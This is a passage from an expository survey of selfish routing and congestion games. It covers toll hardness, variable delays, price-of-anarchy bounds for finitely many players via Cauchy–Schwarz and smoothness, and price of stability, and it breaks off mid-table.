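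Finding the best tolls is hard even with affine latency. Cole and colleagues start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether two paths that never meet can connect two starting points in a network to their respective end points. They attach the roads of Braess's network to these four points, so that the given network replaces the shortcut. If the two paths exist, tolls that close the rest of the given network bring the cost down to 3/2; otherwise the cost is at least 2 under any tolls. An efficient algorithm that always came within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best possible cost could tell these cases apart. Unless P = NP, then, no efficient algorithm has a better guarantee than 4/3, which setting no tolls already achieves.

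*Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003), a short overview of their results, stated that for arbitrary latency functions no efficient algorithm could get within a factor of n^(1−ε) for any ε > 0, which is almost as bad as the worst case. The 2005 paper proves only the affine result. Cole and colleagues write there that they expected most of the others to hold but had been unable to verify the details.

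### When optimal tolls are cheap

Differences between users can reduce the burden of tolls. On the road with latency x¹⁰⁰⁰ from the previous section, the optimal toll of 0.999 leaves the total user cost at 1 when all drivers value time equally. If the 0.7% of drivers who have to move to the wide road disliked tolls far more than the others, a tiny toll would move them.

Cole and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. Arrange the users from 0 to 1 in order of α, so that α(0) belongs to the user who minds tolls least. Suppose a narrow road has almost no delay until a fraction z of the users take it, when its delay rises steeply, and a wide road always takes 1. The toll must cost the user at position z about one unit of time, so it is 1/α(z) in money. The users below z pay it, which costs them ∫₀ᶻ α(a) da / α(z) in total. The delay, which falls almost entirely on the users of the wide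 road, is about 1 − z. If the total user cost is to be at most ρ times the delay, then

∫₀ᶻ α(a) da ≤ (ρ − 1) · α(z) · (1 − z) for every z between 0 and 1.

This condition is only for two roads and a continuous α, but Cole and colleagues proved that it is also sufficient for every network with one origin and one destination. The condition holds for ρ = 2 when α(a) = 1/(1 − a)². With this α, the toll on the road with latency x¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00005, and the total user cost falls from 1 to 0.015, even though the toll is not refunded.

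Few populations look like this. In the example, the drivers whom the toll is barely enough to move to the wide road are about 21,000 times as averse to paying as the drivers who mind it least. If α has an upper limit, as it must with finitely many types, the right side of the condition shrinks to zero as z approaches 1, but the left side does not. No fixed ρ then works, so without refunds optimal tolls can cost users many times the delay that remains.

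### Making roads slower on purpose

The results so far concern fixed tolls set by a planner who knows how much traffic there is. In *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012) studied a planner who can only raise latency functions, must do so before knowing the demand, and has to count the extra delay as part of the social cost. They measure the result by the largest ratio, over all levels of demand, of the equilibrium cost with the raised latencies to the optimal cost with the original ones. They consider parallel roads with affine latency, where the ratio can reach 4/3 without intervention.

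On parallel roads, raising latencies continuously cannot reduce the equilibrium delay. All roads in use have the same delay in equilibrium, before and after the change. If the change moves traffic, some road has more traffic than before, so its delay is at least as long as the old equilibrium delay, and everybody else has that same delay.

Sudden jumps in delay can bring the equilibrium closer to the optimum. On Pigou's roads, let the delay on the narrow road jump to infinity when its load exceeds 1/2. With one unit of traffic, half the drivers take the narrow road in half an hour, and the rest take the wide road in an hour. The drivers on the wide road don't switch, because one more driver on the narrow road would make its delay infinite. The two delays can therefore differ at equilibrium, and nobody suffers the infinite delay. The equilibrium is optimal at every level of demand, so the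 ratio of equilibrium to optimal cost falls from 4/3 to 1.

If the wide road also slows down with traffic, the limit can increase total delay. Take a narrow road with delay x and a wide one with delay 1 + x/R. Without a limit, the ratio is highest when one unit travels, at (4 + 4R)/(4 + 3R). With a limit of 1/2 on the narrow road, the ratio is close to 1 for moderate traffic, but in very heavy traffic the narrow road is underused and the ratio approaches 1 + 1/R. For R = 10, the limit reduces the worst ratio from 1.29 to 1.10, but for R = 2 it would raise it from 1.2 to 1.5. Both formulas give 5/4 at R = 4, so the simple rule is to impose the limit only if R is above 4. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that this rule guarantees a ratio of at most 5/4 for any two roads, and that a similar rule keeps it below 4/3 for any number of parallel roads.

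A better rule for two roads lets the narrow road fill up again in heavy traffic. At a certain load, the road's delay jumps to a higher but finite value and stays there until the original latency function reaches that value. If this plateau starts and ends at the best loads, the ratio is at most 1.192. No rule can get below 1.191 if it keeps latency functions nondecreasing and guarantees that an equilibrium exists. An authority could create such a plateau with a speed limit that applies only when traffic exceeds a certain level, and could impose a hard limit by restricting how many cars may enter per minute.

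This does not contradict the result that tolls are no better than closures with affine latency, because that result is about fixed tolls, which keep the cost of all used routes equal. The jumps on each road depend only on that road's own traffic, but the planner needs to know the other roads' latency functions to decide where to put the jumps. Christodoulou and colleagues left networks more complicated than parallel roads as an open problem. *Optimizing the Social Cost of Congestion Games by Imposing Variable Delays* (2014) required only that the average delay on each resource not fall below its original value, instead of requiring this for every user's delay.

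## From 2004: finitely many players and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

The 4/3 theorem assumes that no single user affects congestion, but a haulage firm with a large fleet does, and so does a computing job that takes up half a machine. With such players, an equilibrium can cost more than 4/3 times the optimum even if latency is affine. In 2005, two teams proved that the largest possible ratio for affine latency is 5/2 if all players have the same size and (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618, if their sizes differ.

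### Why 4/3 fails

The triangle of two-way roads with four drivers, whose equilibria cost 4 and 10, illustrates the problem. Its three places are U, V and W. The roads from V and W to U have no delay, and each of the other four roads has a delay equal to the number of drivers on it. If all four drivers go directly, each is alone on a road with a delay of 1. Each driver could instead make a detour through the third place.

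| Trip | Detour | Delay on the detour | Delay after switching to the direct road |
|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | through W | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| U to W | through V | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| V to W | through U | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| W to V | through U | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

The direct road from U to V has two drivers and a delay of 2. A driver on the detour, where the delay is 3, would switch if its own presence did not affect the delay. But it would be the third driver on the direct road and raise the delay there to 3, so it gains nothing by switching. The same holds for the other three drivers, so the total delay stays at 10.

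The gap between equilibrium and optimal cost in this network comes entirely from the size of the players. With many small drivers, the equilibrium would be optimal, because every delay is proportional to the load.

In the proof of the 4/3 theorem, the equilibrium loads x and the loads y of any other routing satisfy Σₑ ℓₑ(xₑ)xₑ ≤ Σₑ ℓₑ(xₑ)yₑ. When each player adds one unit of load, the equilibrium condition gives only

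Σₑ ℓₑ(xₑ)xₑ ≤ Σₑ ℓₑ(xₑ + 1)yₑ.

For affine latency, this adds Σₑ aₑyₑ to the right side, and the triangle game shows that the addition can be costly.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality compares the products of two lists of numbers with their squares:

Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ ≤ √(Σᵢ uᵢ²) · √(Σᵢ vᵢ²).

Take u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 4). The left side is 1·3 + 2·4 = 11, and the right side is √5 · √25, or about 11.18. If v = (2, 4), which is twice u, both sides equal 10. For lists of two numbers, the right side squared minus the left side squared is (u₁v₂ − u₂v₁)². In the first example, this is 125 − 121 = (4 − 6)² = 4. The difference is zero only if the lists are proportional, which is also true for longer lists.

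To bound the price of anarchy, one has to control a sum of terms aₑxₑyₑ, each of which multiplies an equilibrium load by an optimal load. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by a product of two factors, one that depends only on the equilibrium and one that depends only on the optimum.

### Players of different sizes

*The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005) studies players who each send their traffic along a single route. Player j has size wⱼ, and the load xₑ on road e is the total size of the players using it. The social cost is still Σₑ xₑℓₑ(xₑ), so the delay of a player of size 2 counts twice.

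Let x be the loads at an equilibrium and y the loads at an optimum, and write A and B for their social costs. A player who switches to their optimal route adds at most wⱼ to the load of each road on it. At equilibrium this switch does not pay, so

(delay of player j) ≤ Σ (aₑ(xₑ + wⱼ) + bₑ), summed over the roads of j's optimal route.

Multiply this by wⱼ and add up all players. The left side becomes A. On the right, each road e appears once for every player who uses it in the optimum. The sizes of these players add up to yₑ, and their squares add up to at most yₑ². Therefore

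A ≤ Σₑ (aₑxₑyₑ + bₑyₑ + aₑyₑ²) = Σₑ aₑxₑyₑ + B.

Now apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with uₑ = √aₑ·xₑ and vₑ = √aₑ·yₑ:

Σₑ aₑxₑyₑ ≤ √(Σₑ aₑxₑ²) · √(Σₑ aₑyₑ²) ≤ √A · √B.

The last step only adds the constant delays, which are not negative. So A ≤ √(AB) + B. Dividing by B and writing z for √(A/B) gives

z² ≤ z + 1.

The largest z that satisfies this is the golden ratio, φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, so A/B = z² is at most φ² = φ + 1 = (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618.

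The triangle game reaches this limit if the two drivers who start at U have size φ and the other two have size 1. When everyone goes directly, the loads on the four congestible roads are φ, φ, 1 and 1. When everyone makes a detour, the loads are φ², φ², φ and φ, and each player is again indifferent between the detour and the direct road. Every load is φ times its optimal value, so the social cost is φ² times the optimal cost. Each step of the proof holds with equality because the equilibrium loads are proportional to the optimal ones, no road has more than one player in the optimum, and there are no constant delays.

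Games with players of different sizes may have no equilibrium in which the players don't randomise, but such an equilibrium always exists when latencies are affine. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis proved this in 2004, and *Quantifying the Efficiency of Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2014) presents their proof. It uses a function that changes by exactly twice as much as a player's cost when that player switches.

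### Equal players

If all players have size 1, every load is a whole number, so the loads cannot all grow by a factor of φ. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, used this to lower the bound to 5/2. Awerbuch and colleagues independently proved the same bound.

The proof needs one fact. For all whole numbers α, β ≥ 0,

β(α + 1) ≤ α²/3 + 5β²/3.

Multiplying by 3 and rearranging turns this into α² − 3αβ + 5β² − 3β ≥ 0.

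- For β = 0, the left side is α².
- For β = 1, it is (α − 1)(α − 2), which is negative only between 1 and 2, where there is no whole number.
- For β ≥ 2, it equals (α − 3β/2)² + β(11β/4 − 3), and both parts are positive or zero.

The inequality fails for α = 1.5 and β = 1, so the condition that α and β are whole numbers is necessary. The printed lemma has the 1 added to the wrong variable, as Roughgarden (2015) points out in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, but the proof applies the inequality correctly.

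Let α be the equilibrium load xₑ and β the optimal load yₑ of a resource. Summing the equilibrium conditions gives

A ≤ Σₑ yₑ(aₑ(xₑ + 1) + bₑ) ≤ A/3 + 5B/3,

and therefore A ≤ (5/2)B.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also constructed a game that reaches 5/2 with only three players. It has six machines, h₁, h₂, h₃, g₁, g₂ and g₃, and the delay on each is the number of players who use it.

| Player | Optimal choice | Equilibrium choice |
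|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁, g₁ | g₂, h₂, h₃ |
| 2 | h₂, g₂ | g₃, h₃, h₁ |
| 3 | h₃, g₃ | g₁, h₁, h₂ |

In the optimum nobody shares a machine, and each player's cost is 1 + 1 = 2. In the equilibrium every g machine has one player and every h machine has two, so each player's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If player 1 switched to h₁ and g₁, there would be three players on h₁ and two on g₁, and player 1's cost would still be 3 + 2 = 5, so switching gains nothing. The total cost is 15 in the equilibrium and 6 in the optimum.

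The same pattern works for any larger number of players. With two equal players, the limit is exactly 2. For two players of different sizes, *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) gives exact limits that depend on their sizes, and some of the worst cases occur when the sizes differ only slightly.

Part of the argument goes back to Suri, Toth and Zhou (2007), in *Selfish Load Balancing and Atomic Congestion Games*, who first presented their work in 2004. They studied clients who each choose a single server, and proved a limit of 2.5 for servers of any speed and about 2.15 for servers of equal speed. Awerbuch and colleagues credit them with the two inequalities in their own proof for equal players:

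- xy = x²/3 + 3y²/4 − (x − 3y/2)²/3
- 9y²/8 + 3y/2 − (x − 3y/2)²/2 ≤ 5y²/2

Multiplying the second line by 2/3 and combining it with the first gives the inequality of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, with x for α and y for β.

The three-player game gives each player a different list of choices. If N players all have the same list, the limit is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is 1.86 for three players and 2.29 for ten, and approaches 5/2 as N grows. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias did not know whether this also holds on road networks where everybody makes the same journey. According to Hao and Michini (2023), in *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games*, later work showed that the limit on such networks also approaches 5/2 with affine latency. Hao and Michini proved that a shared journey also makes little difference to the limit for polynomial latency.

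### The player who fares worst

A limit on total cost only loosely limits the cost to any one player. In another of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's games, one driver has to cross k towns in a row, and each town has k − 1 local drivers who also have to cross it. Each town has one short road, with a delay equal to its load, and k − 1 separate long roads, each made up of k stretches like the short road. In the optimum, the through driver takes the short roads and each local driver takes a separate long road, so every driver has a total delay of k.

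But everybody taking the short roads is also an equilibrium. A local driver then has cost k, the same as on an empty long road. The through driver has cost k in every town, for a total of k². With k = 10 there are 91 drivers. Total cost is only 10% above the optimum, but the through driver's cost is 100 instead of 10.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this damage. Suppose every delay equals the load, and let M be the largest cost of any player in the optimum. Let P be the optimal route of the player who fares worst at equilibrium, and |P| the number of roads on it. This player pays at most |P| plus the sum of the equilibrium loads on P. With a list of ones as the second list, the inequality gives

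(Σ_{e∈P} xₑ)² ≤ |P| · Σ_{e∈P} xₑ² ≤ |P| · A.

Here |P| is at most M, and A is at most 5/2 of the optimal total, which is at most NM for N players. So no player's cost exceeds (1 + √(5N/2))M. The example with the towns grows at the same rate in N, because k is about √N.

### From 2.618 back to 4/3

The proof for players of different sizes ended with A ≤ √(AB) + B. Another way to finish it uses the fact that, for any t > 0,

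√(AB) ≤ tA + B/(4t),

because the right side minus the left side is the square of √(tA) − √(B/(4t)). Substituting this gives

A/B ≤ (1 + 1/(4t)) / (1 − t).

The ratio is 3 at t = 1/2 and 2.667 at t = 1/4. It is smallest at t = (√5 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.309, where the numerator is (5 + √5)/4 ≈ 1.809 and the ratio is again 2.618. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, use these two coefficients in a shorter proof of the same limit.

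With many small users, the term that each player adds by switching disappears, and the equilibrium condition becomes A ≤ Σₑ aₑxₑyₑ + Σₑ bₑyₑ. Applying the two inequalities to the first sum with t = 1/4 gives

A ≤ ¼ Σₑ aₑxₑ² + Σₑ aₑyₑ² + Σₑ bₑyₑ ≤ ¼A + B,

which is the 4/3 theorem that Correa and colleagues proved with a triangle and a rectangle. A larger t would reduce the coefficient of aₑyₑ² below 1 but leave that of bₑyₑ at 1, so it would not help on networks with constant delays. If there are none, t = 1/2 gives A ≤ A/2 + B/2, so the equilibrium is optimal, as in the earlier example of two roads with delays x and 2x.

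The same calculation shows how quickly the effect of player size shrinks when all players are equal. Suppose every resource used in the optimum carries at least m players there. Then the extra sum Σₑ aₑyₑ is at most 1/m of Σₑ aₑyₑ², and A is at most (4/3)(1 + 1/m) times B. With m = 100, the bound is about 1.35. *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games* (2016) cites a more general proof that the price of anarchy with finitely many players converges to that of the corresponding nonatomic game as the number of players grows. This requires the players to share the same resources. The game with the h and g machines keeps its ratio of 5/2 even with a thousand players, because no machine ever has more than two.

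### Smoothness

Roughgarden, who first presented the idea in 2009, noticed that these proofs share a pattern. Let s and s* be two outcomes of a game, and let Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) be the cost of player i if i alone switches from s to their choice in s*. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth, for numbers λ > 0 and μ < 1, if every pair of outcomes satisfies

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · SC(s*) + μ · SC(s).

If s is an equilibrium and s* an optimum, then

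SC(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · SC(s*) + μ · SC(s),

where the first inequality is the equilibrium condition and the second is smoothness. Moving the last term to the left gives a price of anarchy of at most λ/(1 − μ).

| Players, with affine latency | λ | μ | λ/(1 − μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small users | 1 | 1/4 | 4/3 |
| Equal players | 5/3 | 1/3 | 5/2 |
| Players of different sizes | 1.809 | 0.309 | 2.618 |

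In the nonatomic case, where there are many small users, the best λ is 1 under mild conditions and μ is the parameter β of Correa and colleagues. Roughgarden suggests that this is why early work on this case needed only one parameter.

In a congestion game with equal players, it is enough to check one resource at a time. The condition is

y · ℓ(x + 1) ≤ λ · yℓ(y) + μ · xℓ(x)

for all whole numbers x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1. If players differ in size, ℓ(x + y) takes the place of ℓ(x + 1), and the loads can be any nonnegative numbers.

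For the latency ℓ(x) = x, each pair of loads gives one linear condition on λ and μ. The loads x = 1 and y = 1 require λ + μ ≥ 2, and x = 2 and y = 1 require λ + 4μ ≥ 3. The two lines cross at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, where λ/(1 − μ) is smallest. The same loads occur in the three-player game, where each g machine has one player and each h machine has two at the equilibrium, and every machine has one in the optimum.

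Roughgarden proved that, for any class of latency functions, the conditions that hold with equality at the best λ and μ can be used to construct games whose ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is arbitrarily close to λ/(1 − μ). So no other method of proof can give a better worst-case bound for congestion games with a given class of latency functions. With affine latency and many small users, two roads are enough to reach the worst case, but games with finitely many players generally need two kinds of resources, arranged in two cycles.

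### Steeper latency functions

The same method works for polynomials. For ℓ(x) = x², the loads x = 2 and y = 1 require λ + 8μ ≥ 9, and x = 3 and y = 1 require λ + 27μ ≥ 16. Both hold with equality at μ = 7/19 and λ = 115/19, which gives a bound of 115/12, or about 9.58.

In 2005 both teams had shown that for polynomials of degree d the price of anarchy grows roughly like d raised to a power proportional to d. According to *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* (2018), Aland and colleagues found the exact value for players of different sizes. It is

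Φ^(d+1), where Φ is the positive solution of (Φ + 1)^d = Φ^(d+1).

For d = 1 the equation is Φ + 1 = Φ², and Φ is the golden ratio. The general formula has a similar explanation. Suppose latencies are xᵈ, each road has one player in the optimum, and every load at equilibrium is Φ times its optimal value. The social cost is then Φ^(d+1) times the optimum, and the equation for Φ means that the players' gains from each switching alone to their optimal route sum to zero.

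Equal players again lead to whole numbers. If k is Φ rounded down, the conditions for equilibrium loads k and k + 1 and an optimal load of 1 determine the limit, which is

((k+1)^(2d+1) − k^(d+1)(k+2)^d) / ((k+1)^(d+1) − (k+2)^d + (k+1)^d − k^(d+1)).

| Degree d | Many small users | Equal players | Players of different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 | 9.91 |
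| 3 | 1.90 | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 268 | 277 |

The numbers are large even if each player chooses only one machine. Awerbuch and colleagues construct such a case with jobs and machines in numbered groups. With four groups of machines, it works as follows.

| Group | Machines | Jobs | Jobs per machine at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

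A job may use machines in its own group, the group just before it, or any later group. A job in group 3 shares its machine with two others. If it moved to a machine in group 2, it would join two jobs and be no better off. The same is true in the other groups, so this assignment is an equilibrium. In the optimum, every job moves back one group and has a machine to itself. If the latency equals the load, the equilibrium has cost 27 and the optimum has cost 15. As the number of groups grows, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost approaches 2 for latency x, 5 for x², 15 for x³ and 52 for x⁴.

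When users are small, the equilibrium never costs more than an optimum with twice the traffic, whatever the latency functions. Awerbuch and colleagues conclude that when players have a definite size, no constant multiple c of the traffic gives the same guarantee for all polynomials. Sending c times the traffic along the optimal routes multiplies the cost by at most c^(d+1), and for any fixed c, the ratio between equilibrium and optimum eventually exceeds this as d grows. If latencies grow faster than every polynomial, the price of anarchy has no upper bound, according to *The Price of Anarchy is Unbounded for Congestion Games with Superpolynomial Latency* (2013).

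### Players who learn instead of calculating

Drivers have to find an equilibrium themselves. If players take turns switching to their best choice, they always reach one, but the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of players, even with affine latency. Bounds on the price of anarchy would mean little if they held only at equilibrium.

Smoothness extends them much further. The proof of λ/(1 − μ) uses the equilibrium condition only once, to rule out that player i gains by switching to sᵢ*. That choice comes from the optimum and does not depend on what anybody is doing at the moment. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over outcomes in which no player gains by committing to one fixed choice, and this is all the proof needs. If E stands for the average over the distribution, then

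E[SC(s)] = Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ · SC(s*) + μ · E[SC(s)],

so the same limit holds with the average cost in place of the cost.

Before Roughgarden's theorem, each extension took separate work. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias first proved a bound of only 2.618 for equal players who randomise, because they applied the inequality to expected loads, which need not be whole numbers. In their second paper they applied it to each outcome before averaging, and proved a bound of 5/2 for all correlated equilibria.

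Coarse correlated equilibria matter because ordinary learning leads to them. Suppose players repeat the same game every day. A player's regret is their average cost so far minus the average cost of the single choice that would have been best in hindsight. Several simple algorithms make regret shrink towards zero whatever the other players do, using only what each choice would have cost on past days. If every player's regret goes to zero, the distribution of past outcomes approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The average social cost is then at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus a term that goes to zero over time. Avrim Blum and colleagues were the first to prove bounds of this kind, which they called the price of total anarchy.

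This holds even if the players never settle down. In one of Roughgarden's examples, four jobs choose among six machines, numbered 0 to 5, and the delay equals the load. Each day the jobs occupy either the three even machines or the three odd ones, with two jobs on one machine and one on each of the others. Suppose play cycles forever through all such outcomes. Each job's average delay is then 3/2. A job that always used the same machine would share it with each of the other three one day in six, so its average delay would also be 1 + 3/6 = 3/2. No job has any regret, although on any given day a job could have had the next machine to itself.

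Smoothness has other consequences that need little extra proof:

- **Tolerant players.** If players accept any cost up to 1 + ε times that of their best alternative, the limit for equal players and affine latency becomes 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε), for ε below 2. It is 2.89 for a tolerance of 10%.
- **More players in the optimum.** With affine latency, an equilibrium costs no more than an optimum with two copies of every player. The general limit with n copies is λ/(n − μ), which is (5/3)/(5/3) = 1 here.
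- **Players on the way to equilibrium.** If the player with the most to gain always moves next, all but a moderate number of the outcomes along the way cost at most slightly more than 5/2 times the optimum. That number grows in proportion to the number of players and to the logarithm of the starting value of the potential function divided by its minimum.

### What smoothness cannot show

A smoothness proof covers all coarse correlated equilibria, so it cannot give a bound below the cost of the worst one. The bound is therefore too high for equilibria without randomising when those cost less. In the game with four jobs and six machines, every equilibrium without randomising puts the jobs on separate machines and is optimal. But it is also an equilibrium for each job to pick a machine at random, and the expected cost is then 3/2 times the optimum. A smoothness proof therefore cannot show that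 the ratio for equilibria without randomising is 1 in this game.

The same is true of parallel roads with affine latency when all players are equal and have the same choices. When players don't randomise, the worst equilibrium has 4/3 of the optimal cost, but the known proofs use more than the fact that no player gains by switching to their choice in the optimum. Roughgarden's theorem shows that smoothness gives the exact worst-case ratio over all games with a given class of latency functions, with no restriction on the strategies. It does not imply the same for each game, or for a narrower class such as parallel roads.

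Some games have no useful λ and μ. Suppose players build a network by choosing whom to link to, and every player's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. If one player switches to their optimal links while the others keep their current ones, the network can become disconnected. The sum in the definition can therefore be infinite even if the current and optimal outcomes both have a finite cost.

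Nadav and Roughgarden's *The Limits of Smoothness* determines exactly which distributions over outcomes the method covers. This set is somewhat larger than the set of coarse correlated equilibria, because some players may have positive regret about their optimal choices as long as all players' regrets sum to at most zero. Bounding the cost of any distribution outside this set requires another argument.

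Smoothness also gives no special bound for the best equilibrium of a game, because its only assumption about s is that no player gains by switching to sᵢ*, which is true of every equilibrium. Proofs about the best equilibrium usually start from the potential function instead and use the equilibrium that minimizes it.

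## From 2004: the best equilibrium and the price of stability

The price of stability is the right measure when somebody can recommend an outcome to the players. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues named it in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, first presented in 2004, and argued for using it with network protocols, which suggest a route to each user. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias make a similar case for correlated equilibria, in which a trusted mediator privately tells each player what to do and can choose the lowest-cost plan that everybody will follow.

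### Rosenthal's potential function

Rosenthal's function is the counterpart of Beckmann's for finitely many players, with a sum in place of the integral:

Φ(s) = Σₑ [ℓₑ(1) + ℓₑ(2) + … + ℓₑ(xₑ)].

Suppose one player switches from route P to route Q.

- On a road that only P contains, the load falls from xₑ to xₑ − 1. The sum loses its last term, ℓₑ(xₑ), which is the delay the player had there.
- On a road that only Q contains, the sum gains the term ℓₑ(xₑ + 1), which is the delay the player now meets.
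- On all other roads, nothing changes.

So Φ changes by exactly as much as the player's own cost, even though the switch also changes the costs of others. A game with finitely many players and strategies has finitely many outcomes, so one of them has the smallest Φ. That outcome is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, because any switch that lowered a player's cost would lower Φ further. Players who take turns making improving switches also reach an equilibrium, because Φ falls every time and no outcome can recur.

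In the triangle game with four drivers, the equilibrium with cost 4 has one driver on each of the four congestible roads, so Φ = 4. The equilibrium with cost 10 has loads of 2, 2, 1 and 1, so Φ = 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8. Here the equilibrium with cost 4 minimizes Φ. In general, the equilibrium that minimizes Φ need not have the lowest cost, but its cost is close to the optimum if Φ is close to the social cost.

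### Sharing the cost of a network

Anshelevich and colleagues first used this idea for users who build a network together. Each of n users wants to connect two places. A link e costs cₑ to build, and each of its x users pays cₑ/x. The social cost is the total cost of the links they build. This is a congestion game, but the cost per user falls with use instead of rising. Rosenthal's argument still works because it doesn't require latency to rise with use.

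Equal sharing is a pricing rule that raises exactly enough to pay for the links, and economists have shown that it is the only rule with certain desirable properties. It differs from marginal-cost pricing because a user who joins a link already in use adds nothing to its cost yet pays cₑ/x, while the other users together save cₑ/x. A marginal-cost toll would have to refund that amount, so nobody would pay for a shared link.

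The worst equilibrium can cost n times the optimum. Suppose n users want to connect the same two places by one of two links, one with cost 1 and one with cost n, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If everybody uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so this is an equilibrium. But if a protocol proposes the cheap link, each user pays 1/n and nobody gains by switching, so the best equilibrium is optimal.

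For networks in general, let H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. A link with x users contributes cₑ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x) to Φ, which is at least cₑ and at most H(n)·cₑ. So for every outcome s,

cost(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ H(n) · cost(s).

Start from an optimal outcome s* and let users make improving switches until they reach an equilibrium s. Since Φ never rises on the way,

cost(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*) ≤ H(n) · cost(s*).

The price of stability is therefore at most H(n), which grows only logarithmically. H(n) is 2.93 for ten users, 5.19 for a hundred and 7.49 for a thousand.

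One network attains this bound. All users start at the same place and have different destinations. User i can either build a private link of cost 1/i or share a link that costs slightly more than 1, say 1.01, and continue from there for free. With four users, the total cost is lowest when they all share that link. Each then pays 0.2525, so user 4 leaves for a private link at 0.25. The remaining three now pay 0.337 each, so user 3 leaves for a link at 0.333. User 2 then leaves a share of 0.505 for a link at 0.5, and user 1, now paying the full 1.01, leaves for a link at 1. The total cost is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08.

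There is no other equilibrium, because if j users share the link, the one with the highest number can switch to a private link that costs at most 1/j, which is less than that user's 1.01/j share. As the price of the shared link approaches 1, the ratio approaches H(n).

This example works only with one-way links. If users could travel in both directions, they could all use the private link of user n, which costs only 1/n, and reach the other destinations from there. For two users with a common origin and two-way links, Anshelevich and colleagues lowered the bound from H(2) = 3/2 to 4/3. In their example, each user has a direct link of cost 2 to the origin, and a link of cost slightly more than 1 joins the two destinations. The optimum costs about 3, but one user would pay slightly more than 2 in it and would switch to the direct link, so the only equilibrium costs 4. In *The Price of Stability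 for Undirected Broadcast Network Design*, Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli proved that the ratio stays below a constant, however many users there are, if every junction is a user who wants to connect to the same source. As of 2018, nobody knew the exact bound for two-way networks in general.

A good equilibrium can be hard to find even when these proofs show that one exists. Anshelevich and colleagues show that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium below a given cost is NP-hard. Users who start from the optimum and keep switching to lower their own costs always reach an equilibrium within the bound, but the number of switches can grow exponentially with the number of users. If users differ in size and pay in proportion to it, the potential function no longer exists, and the price of stability can grow in proportion to the number of users.

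### Affine latency: a first bound of 2

The same steps apply whenever Φ and the social cost stay within a constant factor of each other. With ℓ(x) = ax + b, a resource contributes

a·x(x + 1)/2 + bx

to Φ. This is at least half of its social cost, ax² + bx, and at most all of it. If x is the equilibrium with the smallest potential and y an optimum, then Φ(x) ≤ Φ(y), and SC(x) ≤ 2SC(y) follows just as it did for many small users.

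The best equilibrium therefore costs at most twice the optimum, compared with at most 5/2 times the optimum for the worst. For polynomials of degree d, the sum 1ᵈ + 2ᵈ + … + xᵈ is at least xᵈ⁺¹/(d + 1), so the price of stability is at most d + 1.

The argument uses only the equilibrium's potential. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias improved the bound to 1.6 by also using the fact that no player gains by switching.

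Write A for the social cost of the equilibrium and B for that of the optimum. Doubling the inequality Φ(x) ≤ Φ(y) gives

A + Σₑ (aₑ + bₑ)xₑ ≤ B + Σₑ (aₑ + bₑ)yₑ.

The equilibrium condition, summed over players, gives

A ≤ Σₑ aₑxₑyₑ + Σₑ (aₑ + bₑ)yₑ.

Adding the two and moving the sum with xₑ to the right yields

2A ≤ B + Σₑ aₑ(xₑyₑ + 2yₑ − xₑ) + Σₑ bₑ(2yₑ − xₑ).

For all whole numbers x, y ≥ 0,

xy + 2y − x ≤ x²/8 + 2y².

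This holds because 8 times the difference between the two sides is (x − 4(y − 1))² + 16(y − 1), which is nonnegative when y ≥ 1 and equals x² + 8x when y = 0. The two sums together are therefore at most A/8 + 2B, so 2A ≤ A/8 + 3B, and A ≤ (8/5)B.

### A game in which no proposal helps

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also constructed games in which the best equilibrium has a total cost almost 1.577 times the optimum. Each of N players has two choices. The total cost is lower if everybody makes the first choice, but the second is better for each player whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is therefore for everybody to make the second choice, so a mediator cannot help.

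Ten players are enough to show how it works. There are three kinds of resource:

| Resource | Number | Delay at load x | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each player i | 10 | 148.5x | i, in the good choice |
| One for each ordered pair (i, j) | 90 | 6.5x | i in the bad choice, j in the good choice |
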